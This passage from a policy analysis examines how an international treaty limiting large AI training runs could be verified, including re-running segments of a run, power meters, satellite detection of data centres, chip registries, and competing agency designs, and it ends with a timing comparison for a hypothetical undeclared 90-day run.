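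*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents. It rates detailed hardware inventories, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that plants submit, as low in feasibility because no central body can demand them. It gives a high rating to a public database of news, company announcements, patents and shipping records. Independent researchers could build this database without any government's permission, but it would have gaps.

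### Checking a declared run

Inspectors could check a declared run by repeating parts of it. Suppose the developer saves a copy of the model every ten minutes for 30 days, which divides the run into 4,320 segments. The inspectors choose 50 at random. For each, they load the copy from the start of the segment, repeat the training with the declared data and code, and compare the result with the next saved copy. If 5 per cent of the segments were false, a sample of 50 would have about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

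If the original run used 100,000 chips, a separate cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need about five weeks to repeat even this small sample of 50 segments. Both sides would also have to trust that the cluster would not leak the developer's data and code, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need tests to detect data and code designed to deceive a verifier who repeats only part of the run.

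A successful re-run confirms the developer's declared work, but not that the chips did nothing else. To establish that, inspectors would need to account for all the chips' time. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million H100-hours. A site with 100,000 of these chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 160 million of them, the remaining 56 million are too few for a second run of that size.

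That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. At 60 per cent, the same run would take only 46 million chip-hours and would fit into the gap. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilisation an operator could achieve as another problem that still needs research.

Power meters could narrow the gap and need not depend on the operator's equipment. But the energy used by one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator could use less energy for the declared work and use the difference for hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They found that if the verifier had only power readings, an operator could hide work equal to at least 41 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. That share fell to about 6 per cent in the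 most restricted case, in which the verifier could also re-run the declared work.

Meters are more promising for telling whether a site is training a model at all. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering users' questions produces no such rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, reports that a meter outside the operator's control could pick out at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work from one step to the next, hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but at least 87 per cent of disguised runs were still detectable over a full day. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with this disguise also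 took roughly two to nearly four times as much compute.

These detection rates come from simulated power data, not from a working data centre. Other machines whose power use has a similar rhythm could set off false alarms. If measurements at real sites confirm the results, an inspectorate could use cheap meters to decide which sites to inspect more closely, and rely on other methods to measure the size of a training run.

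Inspectors could also record the data entering and leaving a site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that converts all this traffic into time-stamped hashes, short codes from which nobody can reconstruct the original data. If inspectors later ask, the operator must show that the declared work matches the hashes. Inspectors would not have to read the traffic as it passed, but the method works only at data centres they know about.

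The most direct method would be a tamper-proof counter inside each chip. H100 chips already count their operations, but their counters are meant for finding faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's software. Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and another four years to deploy enough of them. Chips sold in the meantime would need external monitoring.

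### Looking for undeclared data centres

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and can fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, where a row of large cooling towers would stand out. A site a tenth of that size has cooling equipment similar to that on the roofs of hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips can fit into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

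Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at around 10 megawatts. They rely on one open-source program, which found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, though deliberate concealment would make sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

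How easily a hidden site could break a limit on training depends on the threshold. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in a month, but would need most of a year for 10²⁶. Inspectors would therefore have more time under the higher threshold to notice deliveries of chips, electricity use or careless talk. The four proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁴ in a month, and satellites would probably miss a site that small.

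Electricity records help in much the same range. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for an inspectorate to investigate one by one. But the same estimate put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power.

Whistleblowers could report a site of any size. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use because they require no new technology. But how well the programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Building and running a site with 100,000 chips involves many workers and suppliers. A smaller military project might employ only people the government had vetted, and the government could threaten their families.

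The treaty itself could make hidden sites easier to detect by banning concealment and protecting national technical means, such as satellites, from interference. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that in the Uppsala data on past agreements, all seven bans on concealment and all ten clauses protecting national technical means come from bilateral treaties. An AI treaty with many parties would also benefit from both, since most governments would depend on a few countries' satellites.

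Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres. That seems right for new chips, because a secret site can't do much without them. Inspectors would still have to search for chips that countries bought or smuggled before the treaty took effect.

### Runs split across sites or borders

Suppose a developer trains one model at four data centres in four regions, and each centre contributes 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is over the threshold, but the inspectors in each region would find a run well below it, so they could do their work perfectly and report no violation.

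The need to combine records from different regions is one of the strongest technical arguments against leaving AI verification to separate regional bodies. They could exchange records, but they would need a common format, a common way to identify developers and someone to add up the totals. An agency that received declarations from every country could combine them itself.

Splitting a training run across data centres used to be impractical because the chips have to exchange a great deal of data. It is becoming easier, and Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Developers who expected inspections would have a new reason to split their runs, so inspectors might have to monitor data centres that would be harmless on their own.

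One remedy is to divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry answers to users' questions, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart believe that operators could do this with minor changes to existing technology, if inspectors could check the cables. This arrangement would suit sites that only run finished models.

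A developer can also move a training run abroad by renting computers there. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large run, and cloud companies confirm the notification before they provide the computers. A customer could still rent a little computing power from each of several companies. To detect this, the companies would have to report how much they had sold to each customer, and the verifier would have to recognise the same customer under different names.

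A developer might also stop a run just below the threshold and continue it a month later as an "update". Erben and colleagues would prevent this by counting all the computation that directly contributes to a model's parameters, apart from specific exclusions. The records would then have to cover every later version of the model, even if another company trained it further.

### What works in 2026

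| Method | Best use | Readiness in 2025 and 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On-site visits and cameras** | Counting chips | Usable now | Need access to sensitive sites |
| **Chip registry** | Tracking new chips | Feasible, but no international body runs one | Misses smuggled chips and many older ones |
| **Satellites and public records** | Finding large sites | In use by researchers | Weak below about 10 megawatts |
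| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Any violation | Usable now | Depend on who knows and who will talk |
| **Power meters** | Detecting that training is under way | Tested on chips and in simulations | Measure the size of a run poorly |
| **Network recording** | Checking known sites | Designs and early research | Needs devices that both sides trust |
| **Re-running parts of a run** | Confirming declared work | Needs a mutually trusted cluster | Can't find undeclared sites |
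| **Secure counters in chips** | Measuring compute | Years of development | Tampering, and older chips lack them |

Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty most needs, such as secure counters and cryptographic proof of what a chip has done, are the least mature. Baker and colleagues think that both built-in and external devices could be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. They still expect that governments could eventually verify compliance in six largely independent ways.

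Experts disagree about how soon compliance with AI rules could be verified. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that verifying rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted experts on verification built into chips, and their estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". That range suggests that governments should pay for trials before making a treaty depend on the technology.

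Until then, a treaty would have to rely mostly on people inside data centres. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often make up for missing technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would monitor even small groups of chips, reaches a similar but stricter conclusion. It expects that, until remote methods mature, inspectors would have to watch chips continuously on site or operators would have to switch them off.

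### Inspection and secrecy

Governments may refuse such access even if they want the treaty. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why arms control is rare by pointing to a conflict between assurance and security. Inspectors need enough access to show that a country is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if:

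least access that would reassure the rival ≤ most access that the inspected country can safely allow

According to one theory of arms control, negotiations will fail if verifying the limits requires more access than a country can safely allow, even when both countries would prefer mutual compliance. An article in War on the Rocks, an American military affairs publication, applies this theory to AI, starting with the 1963 test-ban talks. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections were valuable, but inspections could also be used for spying. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

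The conflict between inspection and secrecy is worse for some technologies than others. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use, so satellites can count them without revealing much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who examines it may learn a company's trade secrets. AI data centres are large, like silos, and use a lot of electricity. But like fermenters they can have several uses, and the same chips may serve customers, scientists and intelligence agencies.

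Satellites and sensors can replace some visits, but better analysis also makes the data that a country has agreed to share more revealing. A data centre might, for example, send inspectors a power reading every second to prove that it is not training a large model. A rival with access to the readings might work out how often the developer starts experiments, how often its machines fail and how quickly it could mobilise them in a crisis. Even a narrow report can reveal a lot when combined with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records.

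The inspected government also has to consider that a rival could store today's data and analyse them later with better AI. As AI improves, inspectors can detect more cheating with the same data, but governments have more reason to withhold them.

The article proposes "filterability", which means separating evidence of compliance from other information before anything leaves the site. The power meter could analyse its readings on the spot and send only a yes or no once a day. The inspected country would be able to check what the meter had collected, kept and sent. According to the article, nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. Filtering would also make mistakes harder to investigate, because inspectors who received an unexpected "yes" would have no readings to examine.

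The choice of verifier also affects the conflict between verification and secrecy. Party-on-party inspection would give the United States and China direct access to each other's secrets. An agency could withhold the raw data from both governments and report only its conclusions. But its staff would include citizens of many countries, and governments remember that the United States used UNSCOM to gather intelligence in Iraq. An agency would therefore do more to ease the conflict if it never held the most sensitive data.

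### Where the chips and data centres are

AI computing is far more concentrated than the nuclear industry. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs data that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China (including chips that China makes itself) and the remaining 18 per cent in all other countries. Epoch AI also calculated that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

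The Chinese share is uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI count of large clusters in May 2025 gave China 15 per cent. The two figures measure different things, so they don't prove that its share has fallen. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such data on Chinese clusters as lower-bound estimates because the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. A verifier would therefore have less complete public information about China than about countries that publish more.

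The three largest data centres in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) are all in the United States. In November 2026, the computers at Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a power capacity of about 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 at Colossus 2 in Tennessee and 824 at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts in Wisconsin by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

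Epoch AI's list also shows how much outsiders can learn without a right of inspection. Its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and building permits, then study satellite images and sometimes drone or thermal pictures. They expect about 80 per cent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is accurate enough to identify a site that needs inspecting, but not to tell whether a training run used 9 × 10²⁵ operations or 1.1 × 10²⁶.

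Even fewer places make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies make the high-speed memory the chips need: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. China is building its own industry, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

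| Place | Main role | Regional organisation | Could it inspect AI chips or data centres today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 72 per cent of AI compute; memory | Organization of American States | No |
| **China** | About 10 per cent of AI compute; Huawei's chips | Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | No |
| **Taiwan** | Nearly all leading chips | Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), as "Chinese Taipei" | No |
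| **South Korea** | Memory | APEC | No |
| **Netherlands** | Chip-making machines | European Union | Partly, through EU law on AI models |
| **Malaysia** | Data centres in Johor; possible smuggling route | ASEAN | No |

The United States and China share no regional body with inspection powers. Both belong to APEC, along with Taiwan, South Korea and Malaysia, but APEC is a forum for economic cooperation and has no inspectors. Giving it inspectors would amount to creating a new agency, and the Netherlands, which is not an APEC member, would still be outside it.

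Regional organisations could do some of the work. The EU has experienced nuclear inspectors and a compute threshold in its law, and it could check where ASML's machines go. ASEAN could help compare Malaysia's export records with the servers that arrive in China. But neither could inspect the two countries that hold more than 80 per cent of the compute, and an agreement on AI training would achieve little without those countries.

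Taiwan's status would be a problem for a global agency too. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and China would object to any arrangement that treated it as a state. The IAEA applies safeguards in Taiwan without admitting it as a member, so there is at least one precedent for a solution.

### Inspectors' pay and the pace of change

According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Paying a hundred inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has, would cost at most $13 million a year on inspectors' salaries but at least $50 million on engineers' salaries. The OPCW spends less than $50 million a year on all its verification.

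The agency would need fewer than a hundred such engineers, because technicians can count chips, check seals and install meters, and accountants can compare delivery records. But someone has to judge whether a piece of training code is what the developer claims, and the people who can do that well are those AI companies most want to hire. The agency could borrow them from industry, as ABACC borrows its inspectors from nuclear plants, but they would then be inspecting their employers' competitors or companies they might hope to work for later.

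A rule based on compute is easier for inspectors to check than one based on what a model can do. They only have to establish how many operations a training run used, whereas judging whether a model is dangerous takes expertise that the companies themselves are still developing. However, the number of operations becomes a less reliable measure of danger as developers find more efficient methods.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the chemical weapons inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work. If an AI treaty took as long to enter into force as the chemical weapons treaty did, two to eight of these cycles would pass before its first inspection.

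The threshold would also need revising, and governments could disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Erben and colleagues want it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so it would have to rise as developers used more compute. Koopmanschap and Barten want it to cover every training run that could produce a dangerous model, so it would have to fall as training became more efficient. Lowering it would mean checking smaller data centres, which inspectors find hardest to detect.

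The agency would therefore need the authority to change its methods, and perhaps the threshold, without new ratifications. Even then, the inspected countries would want to test each new device for hidden surveillance before letting it in. That could take years, as it did with ABACC's new way of sampling uranium.

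## Proposals for who should verify an AI agreement

The most detailed proposals for verifying limits on AI would create a new international agency, but they differ on who should control it. One would give the United States and China a veto over everything the agency does, while another would probably leave China out. Other proposals rely on existing bodies, such as the European Commission and national AI institutes, or on the United States and China checking each other directly.

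### A technical body under two governments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation, believes that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 it published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with a commentary on each of its fifteen articles. Because the draft is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, it sets very low limits on training. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the 2023 American order, and requires approval for any run above 10²². The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

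An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would set policy and the budget, appoint a Director-General and approve challenge inspections, all by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, check how operators use them and receive reports from member governments. The Director-General could change a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. This would partly meet the need for rules that keep up with AI, since changing a threshold would not require members to ratify the treaty again.

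A developer planning a run above 10²² operations would have to give the technical body its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation. An American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could then ask for saved copies of the model and pause the run if it saw something worrying. These rules would apply in every member country, so a laboratory in France or India would need both American and Chinese approval.

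Governments would also have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility within 120 days. They would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The draft sets the threshold at 16 because few individuals own that many, and because such a cluster would need about a week to reach 10²² operations. That estimate assumes the chips run at full speed, and at 40 per cent of their peak they would need about 18 days.

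More efficient training methods would weaken these limits, so the draft restricts some research too. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to work on restricted subjects, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could keep track of that many people, but finding out what researchers are thinking about in private is much harder than counting chips.

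The Council is the weakest part of the design. The draft compares it to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but no government has a veto on that Board. A council of two that acts by consensus can't order an inspection of either member against its will. Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, the draft doesn't stop an accused member from voting on its own inspection.

MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes the draft as a bilateral agreement that other countries would later join. The United States and China would each keep their own verification, run by their intelligence services, and the technical body would have to pass them everything it collected, unfiltered. This is close to the two countries inspecting each other with a shared office, while all other members would deal with a dedicated agency that the two governments control and pay for.

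There are good reasons for this. The two governments lead in AI and would probably refuse to let a majority of other states decide what inspectors could see. Changes are also quicker when only two governments have to agree. But the other members would have little protection if the two agreed to overlook each other's violations, or used inspection data to spy on a third country's companies.

### An agency backed by control of chips

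An older proposal relies on chips to persuade governments to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor and inspect, and help countries share the benefits of AI. The IAEA similarly combines oversight with sharing benefits. The proposed agency would check that companies and governments developed advanced AI safely, but would not try to stop its development.

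The agency would get its power from a separate Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. Chips become outdated quickly, so a country couldn't rely on a stockpile after leaving. The chip registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

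Belfield expects the agency to grow in five phases. National AI institutes would first test advanced models, then share their data and methods. Governments would agree common standards at international AI summits and begin monitoring compliance, mostly by comparing what companies did with their published policies. Inspections of data centres would come last. The IAEA took about thirteen years to agree its model for inspections under the NPT, and Belfield regards on-site inspection of AI as a similarly distant goal. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might only open randomly chosen racks to check that nobody had tampered with the chips' monitoring features.

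This gradual approach is easier for governments to accept than the MIRI draft, but it probably leaves out China. Belfield's reasons are general hostility between the US and China, China's objections to American export controls, and fears of Chinese espionage. An agency of American allies could still cover most of the world's AI compute and nearly the whole chip supply chain. But before accepting a limit themselves, American officials would most want to know what Chinese developers were doing, and the agency could not tell them.

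The threat to withhold chips may also have weakened since 2024. Belfield judged smuggling to be relatively small, but Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute. Some importers that depend on American chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, would still have a strong reason to cooperate. Belfield accepts that they might resent the agreement because it would divide countries into those allowed to have advanced chips and those not, much as the NPT did with nuclear weapons.

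### Inspections that no government has to request

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a third agency, with institutions like the OPCW's and a monitoring network inspired by the test-ban organisation's. The network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with readings that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important data centres routinely, and others when a government asked or the network detected something unusual.

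Their most original idea is to trigger inspections automatically, because states' reluctance to accuse one another has left the OPCW's challenge inspections unused. An unexplained surge in computing would set off an inspection without any state having to make an accusation, so even a small state could see a powerful neighbour inspected without provoking it.

But the trigger would have to be accurate. Suppose the network watches 800 data centres and gives a false alarm at each one every 1,000 days on average. That makes 292 false alarms a year (800 × 365 ÷ 1,000), more than the 210 industrial inspections the OPCW plans for 2026. The number of data centres and the false-alarm rate are invented, but they suggest that most alarms should lead first to a question or a second measurement. Someone would then have to decide which answers were good enough, and governments would try to influence that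 decision.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation to verify an AI agreement, rather than the IAEA taking it on as an extra task. They leave open how to staff it, how sensitive its triggers should be and what access inspectors would have. Access is the hardest of these to negotiate, and a trigger is of little use if the inspected country can keep inspectors out.

### Does the nuclear model fit?

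All these designs borrow from nuclear or chemical inspections. When politicians and company leaders called for an "IAEA for AI" in 2023, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London think tank, argued that the nuclear model would not work. Belfield answers three criticisms that they and others made that year: that governments did not agree on the danger, that AI is intangible software, and that the IAEA had failed.

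The reply about software is the most convincing. A finished model is a file that anyone can copy, but training a very large one takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Belfield adds that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

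That reply holds only while advanced AI needs so much hardware. Belfield says the case for the agency would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or could easily spread training over many sites. The reply also doesn't cover models that already exist. The MIRI draft bans further training of such models if it uses more than 10²³ operations, on the grounds that nobody can take back released models.

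Belfield replied that testing would supply the missing evidence of danger, and that the main governments already agreed to a remarkable degree that advanced AI could threaten national security. That has not led them to agree on inspection, though. The criticism still has force in 2026, when the American president opposes global rules on AI.

The IAEA's record is mixed, and its inspectors have mostly found what their mandate and access allowed them to look for.

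### What the European Commission can already do

The European Commission's AI Office is the nearest thing to a regional AI inspectorate. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents and test a model itself or have independent experts do so. It can also require the developer to give access to the model through an interface or to hand over its source code. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce it or take the model off the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

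Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the AI Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. These rules apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, so the Commission's AI Office has more influence over foreign developers than any nuclear-weapon-free zone has over foreign arsenals.

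But the AI Act regulates products, whereas a treaty verifier would have to find secret projects. The Act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes, or to models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. A company that trained a model in Texas and never offered it in Europe would have no duty to tell the European Commission about it. The Act's articles on general-purpose models provide for access to documents, code and models, but not for entering a data centre to count chips.

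American and Chinese rules also rely on developers' reports about their own systems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board does not consider such reports a substitute for external verification.

Other regional organisations have done less. ASEAN published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024, and the African Union adopted a continental AI strategy the same year. Neither document provides for inspectors or requires anyone to report training runs. ASEAN would have a more obvious role in a treaty than the African Union because of Malaysia's data centres, but its members would first have to give it powers they have been reluctant to give it over nuclear weapons.

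### Certifying countries

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify whole jurisdictions instead of inspecting companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check that the country's laws and regulators met a common standard. If a country was not certified, certified countries would refuse to import its goods made with the help of AI, and could also deny it advanced chips. Trager and colleagues modelled the proposal on the international bodies that set standards for civil aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering.

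Certification needs far fewer international inspectors than Belfield's agency, which would examine individual companies and data centres, although Belfield sees the two designs as points on a spectrum. Certification also keeps trade secrets within each country, but it relies on national regulators to report their own country's violations. That may be enough for aviation safety, where a government gains little from letting its airlines fly unsafely. But a government that thinks a secret training run would give it a military advantage has a reason to keep its regulator away from the site.

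The forum post *Local detours on a narrow path* raises the same concern about China, where it describes truly independent regulators as unrealistic. It still cites Chinese nuclear power as a useful precedent. IAEA inspectors work there alongside two Chinese bodies, both within Communist Party-led ministries, and the arrangement has produced competent technical checks. Those checks cover civilian plants that China has agreed to open, so they are better evidence that inspectors can work with such regulators than that the regulators would expose a military project.

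National AI institutes could provide the local half of such a system. The British and American institutes already test advanced models, and Belfield imagines institutes telling each other when a company plans to start a training run. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that countries with such institutes build the technical capacity for verification together. The institutes would also be a good source of trained staff for a later agency. But if they verified their own countries, they would have the problem of self-inspection that critics once saw in Euratom, and they would lack the staff from neighbouring countries who reduced it there.

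| Proposal | Likely members | Who would do the checking | Pressure on governments that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRI draft** | Most states, led by the United States and China | American and Chinese inspectors, with a technical body | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| **Belfield's agency** | American allies, probably without China | National institutes at first, later the agency's auditors | Loss of advanced chips |
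| **Uppsala inspectorate** | Many states | A monitoring network and permanent inspectors | Left open |
| **Certification of jurisdictions** | States that meet a common standard | National regulators, whom an international body reviews | Loss of trade and chips |
| **AI Office** | The EU's 27 members | Commission officials and independent experts | Fines on companies and removal of their models from the market |

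### Direct checks between Washington and Beijing

On 24 November 2026, twelve researchers, including several from China, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what the US and Chinese governments could verify between themselves. They start with goals for governing AI and examine how to turn them into specific claims that another country can check. They discuss verification based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure, and regard the three approaches as complementary. They also want the two countries to research verification methods that both can trust.

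Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both governments would accept will take more research, testing and talks with officials and companies. But joint research could start before any treaty. American and Chinese engineers who had tried to defeat the same power meter would have better grounds for trusting it than officials who had only read its specifications.

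MIRI also expects its agreement to come in stages. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking their own chips. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. After that, they would negotiate limits and test inspection procedures together. Other countries would join once the two had an agreement.

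If the two AI powers check each other directly, all other countries have to trust them. Non-nuclear states made the same complaint about American–Russian arms control. For AI, the complaint is somewhat weaker because the two powers involved hold more than 80 per cent of the compute and most other governments have no large training runs to check. But people everywhere would bear the consequences if the two misjudged each other or agreed to ignore a violation.

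### What governments had agreed by November 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump also said that the United States would not slow down and did not want to share much with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters. Any serious inspection arrangement would require some openness, and the MIRI draft accepts that the United States would lose its lead under one.

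On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

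The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, though Washington had tightened its controls on chip technology only days before (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). At the regional summit there, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government announced a way to check this.

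An alert channel isn't verification, because it carries only what a government chooses to report, but it could become a first step towards verification. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with specialist subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity experts, and a procedure for reviewing incidents afterwards. Officials who regularly had to explain incidents to their counterparts would at least learn what evidence the other side found persuasive. IFP goes further and recommends that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. Its report cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

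In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue between governments on AI. The panel can help governments agree about the risks, and Belfield's critics considered such agreement a condition for any agency. But the panel has no inspectors, and the dialogue has no power to judge whether a country has kept a promise.

### An undeclared run lasting 90 days

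The proposals are easier to compare if each has to deal with the same violation. Suppose a treaty requires governments to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations before it starts, and one government secretly lets a company train for 90 days. All of the following are assumptions:

- The site has 40,000 H100s, which run at 40 per cent of their peak. They pass 10²⁶ operations after about 72 days and finish at 1.24 × 10²⁶.
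- On day 20, satellite images and delivery records convince another government that something is wrong.
- The accused government denies everything and takes all the time the rules allow.
- Inspectors need 14 days to examine the site and report. The governing body needs another 7 to decide.

If both governments belong to a regional body that uses the African treaty's timetable, the two periods for explanations (30 days, then 45) take the case from day 20 to day 95, by which time the training run has already finished. Assuming the body needs 7 days to call a special session and an outside inspectorate needs 7 more to send a team, inspectors enter on day 109 and the regional body decides on day 130.

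**A dedicated agency.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives the accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and 5 days to clarify it, with clarification ending on day 25. If the Council then takes two days to approve an inspection and the government opens the site within the required 24 hours, inspectors enter on day 28, and the Council could make a finding on day 49. An accused government that sits on the Council can veto the inspection.

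Under the chemical treaty's rules, the accuser could avoid the veto and request an inspection on day 20. If the team took two days to travel and spent four more arguing with its hosts about access, it would enter on day 26, and the council would decide on day 47.

If regional inspectors in a two-layer system had Euratom's right to go anywhere at any time, and that right also covered undeclared data centres, they could enter on day 21 and the regional body could decide on day 42. A global agency with the MIRI timetable and no veto for the accused would enter on day 28 and reach its own conclusion on day 49.

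**Party-on-party inspection.** If the two governments have agreed to admit each other to suspected sites at two days' notice, the accuser's officials enter on day 22 and report to their own government on day 36. A joint commission can discuss the report but can't make a finding unless the accused agrees. Without the right to enter, the accuser has only its satellites and intelligence.

| System | Inspectors enter | Share of run completed | Finding | Latest suspicion that gets inspectors in by day 90 | Main obstacle |
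|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regional, African calendar** | Day 109 | All of it | Day 130 | Day 1 | Two long periods for explanations |
| **Agency, MIRI timetable** | Day 28 | 31 per cent | Day 49 | Day 82 | Veto by a Council member |
| **Agency, chemical treaty's rules** | Day 26 | 29 per cent | Day 47 | Day 84 | A government must dare to ask |
| **Two layers** | Day 21, then day 28 | 23 and 31 per cent | Days 42 and 49 | Day 89, then day 82 | No such body covers the United States or China |
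| **Party-on-party** | Day 22 | 24 per cent | No joint finding | Day 88 | The accused must agree to any finding |

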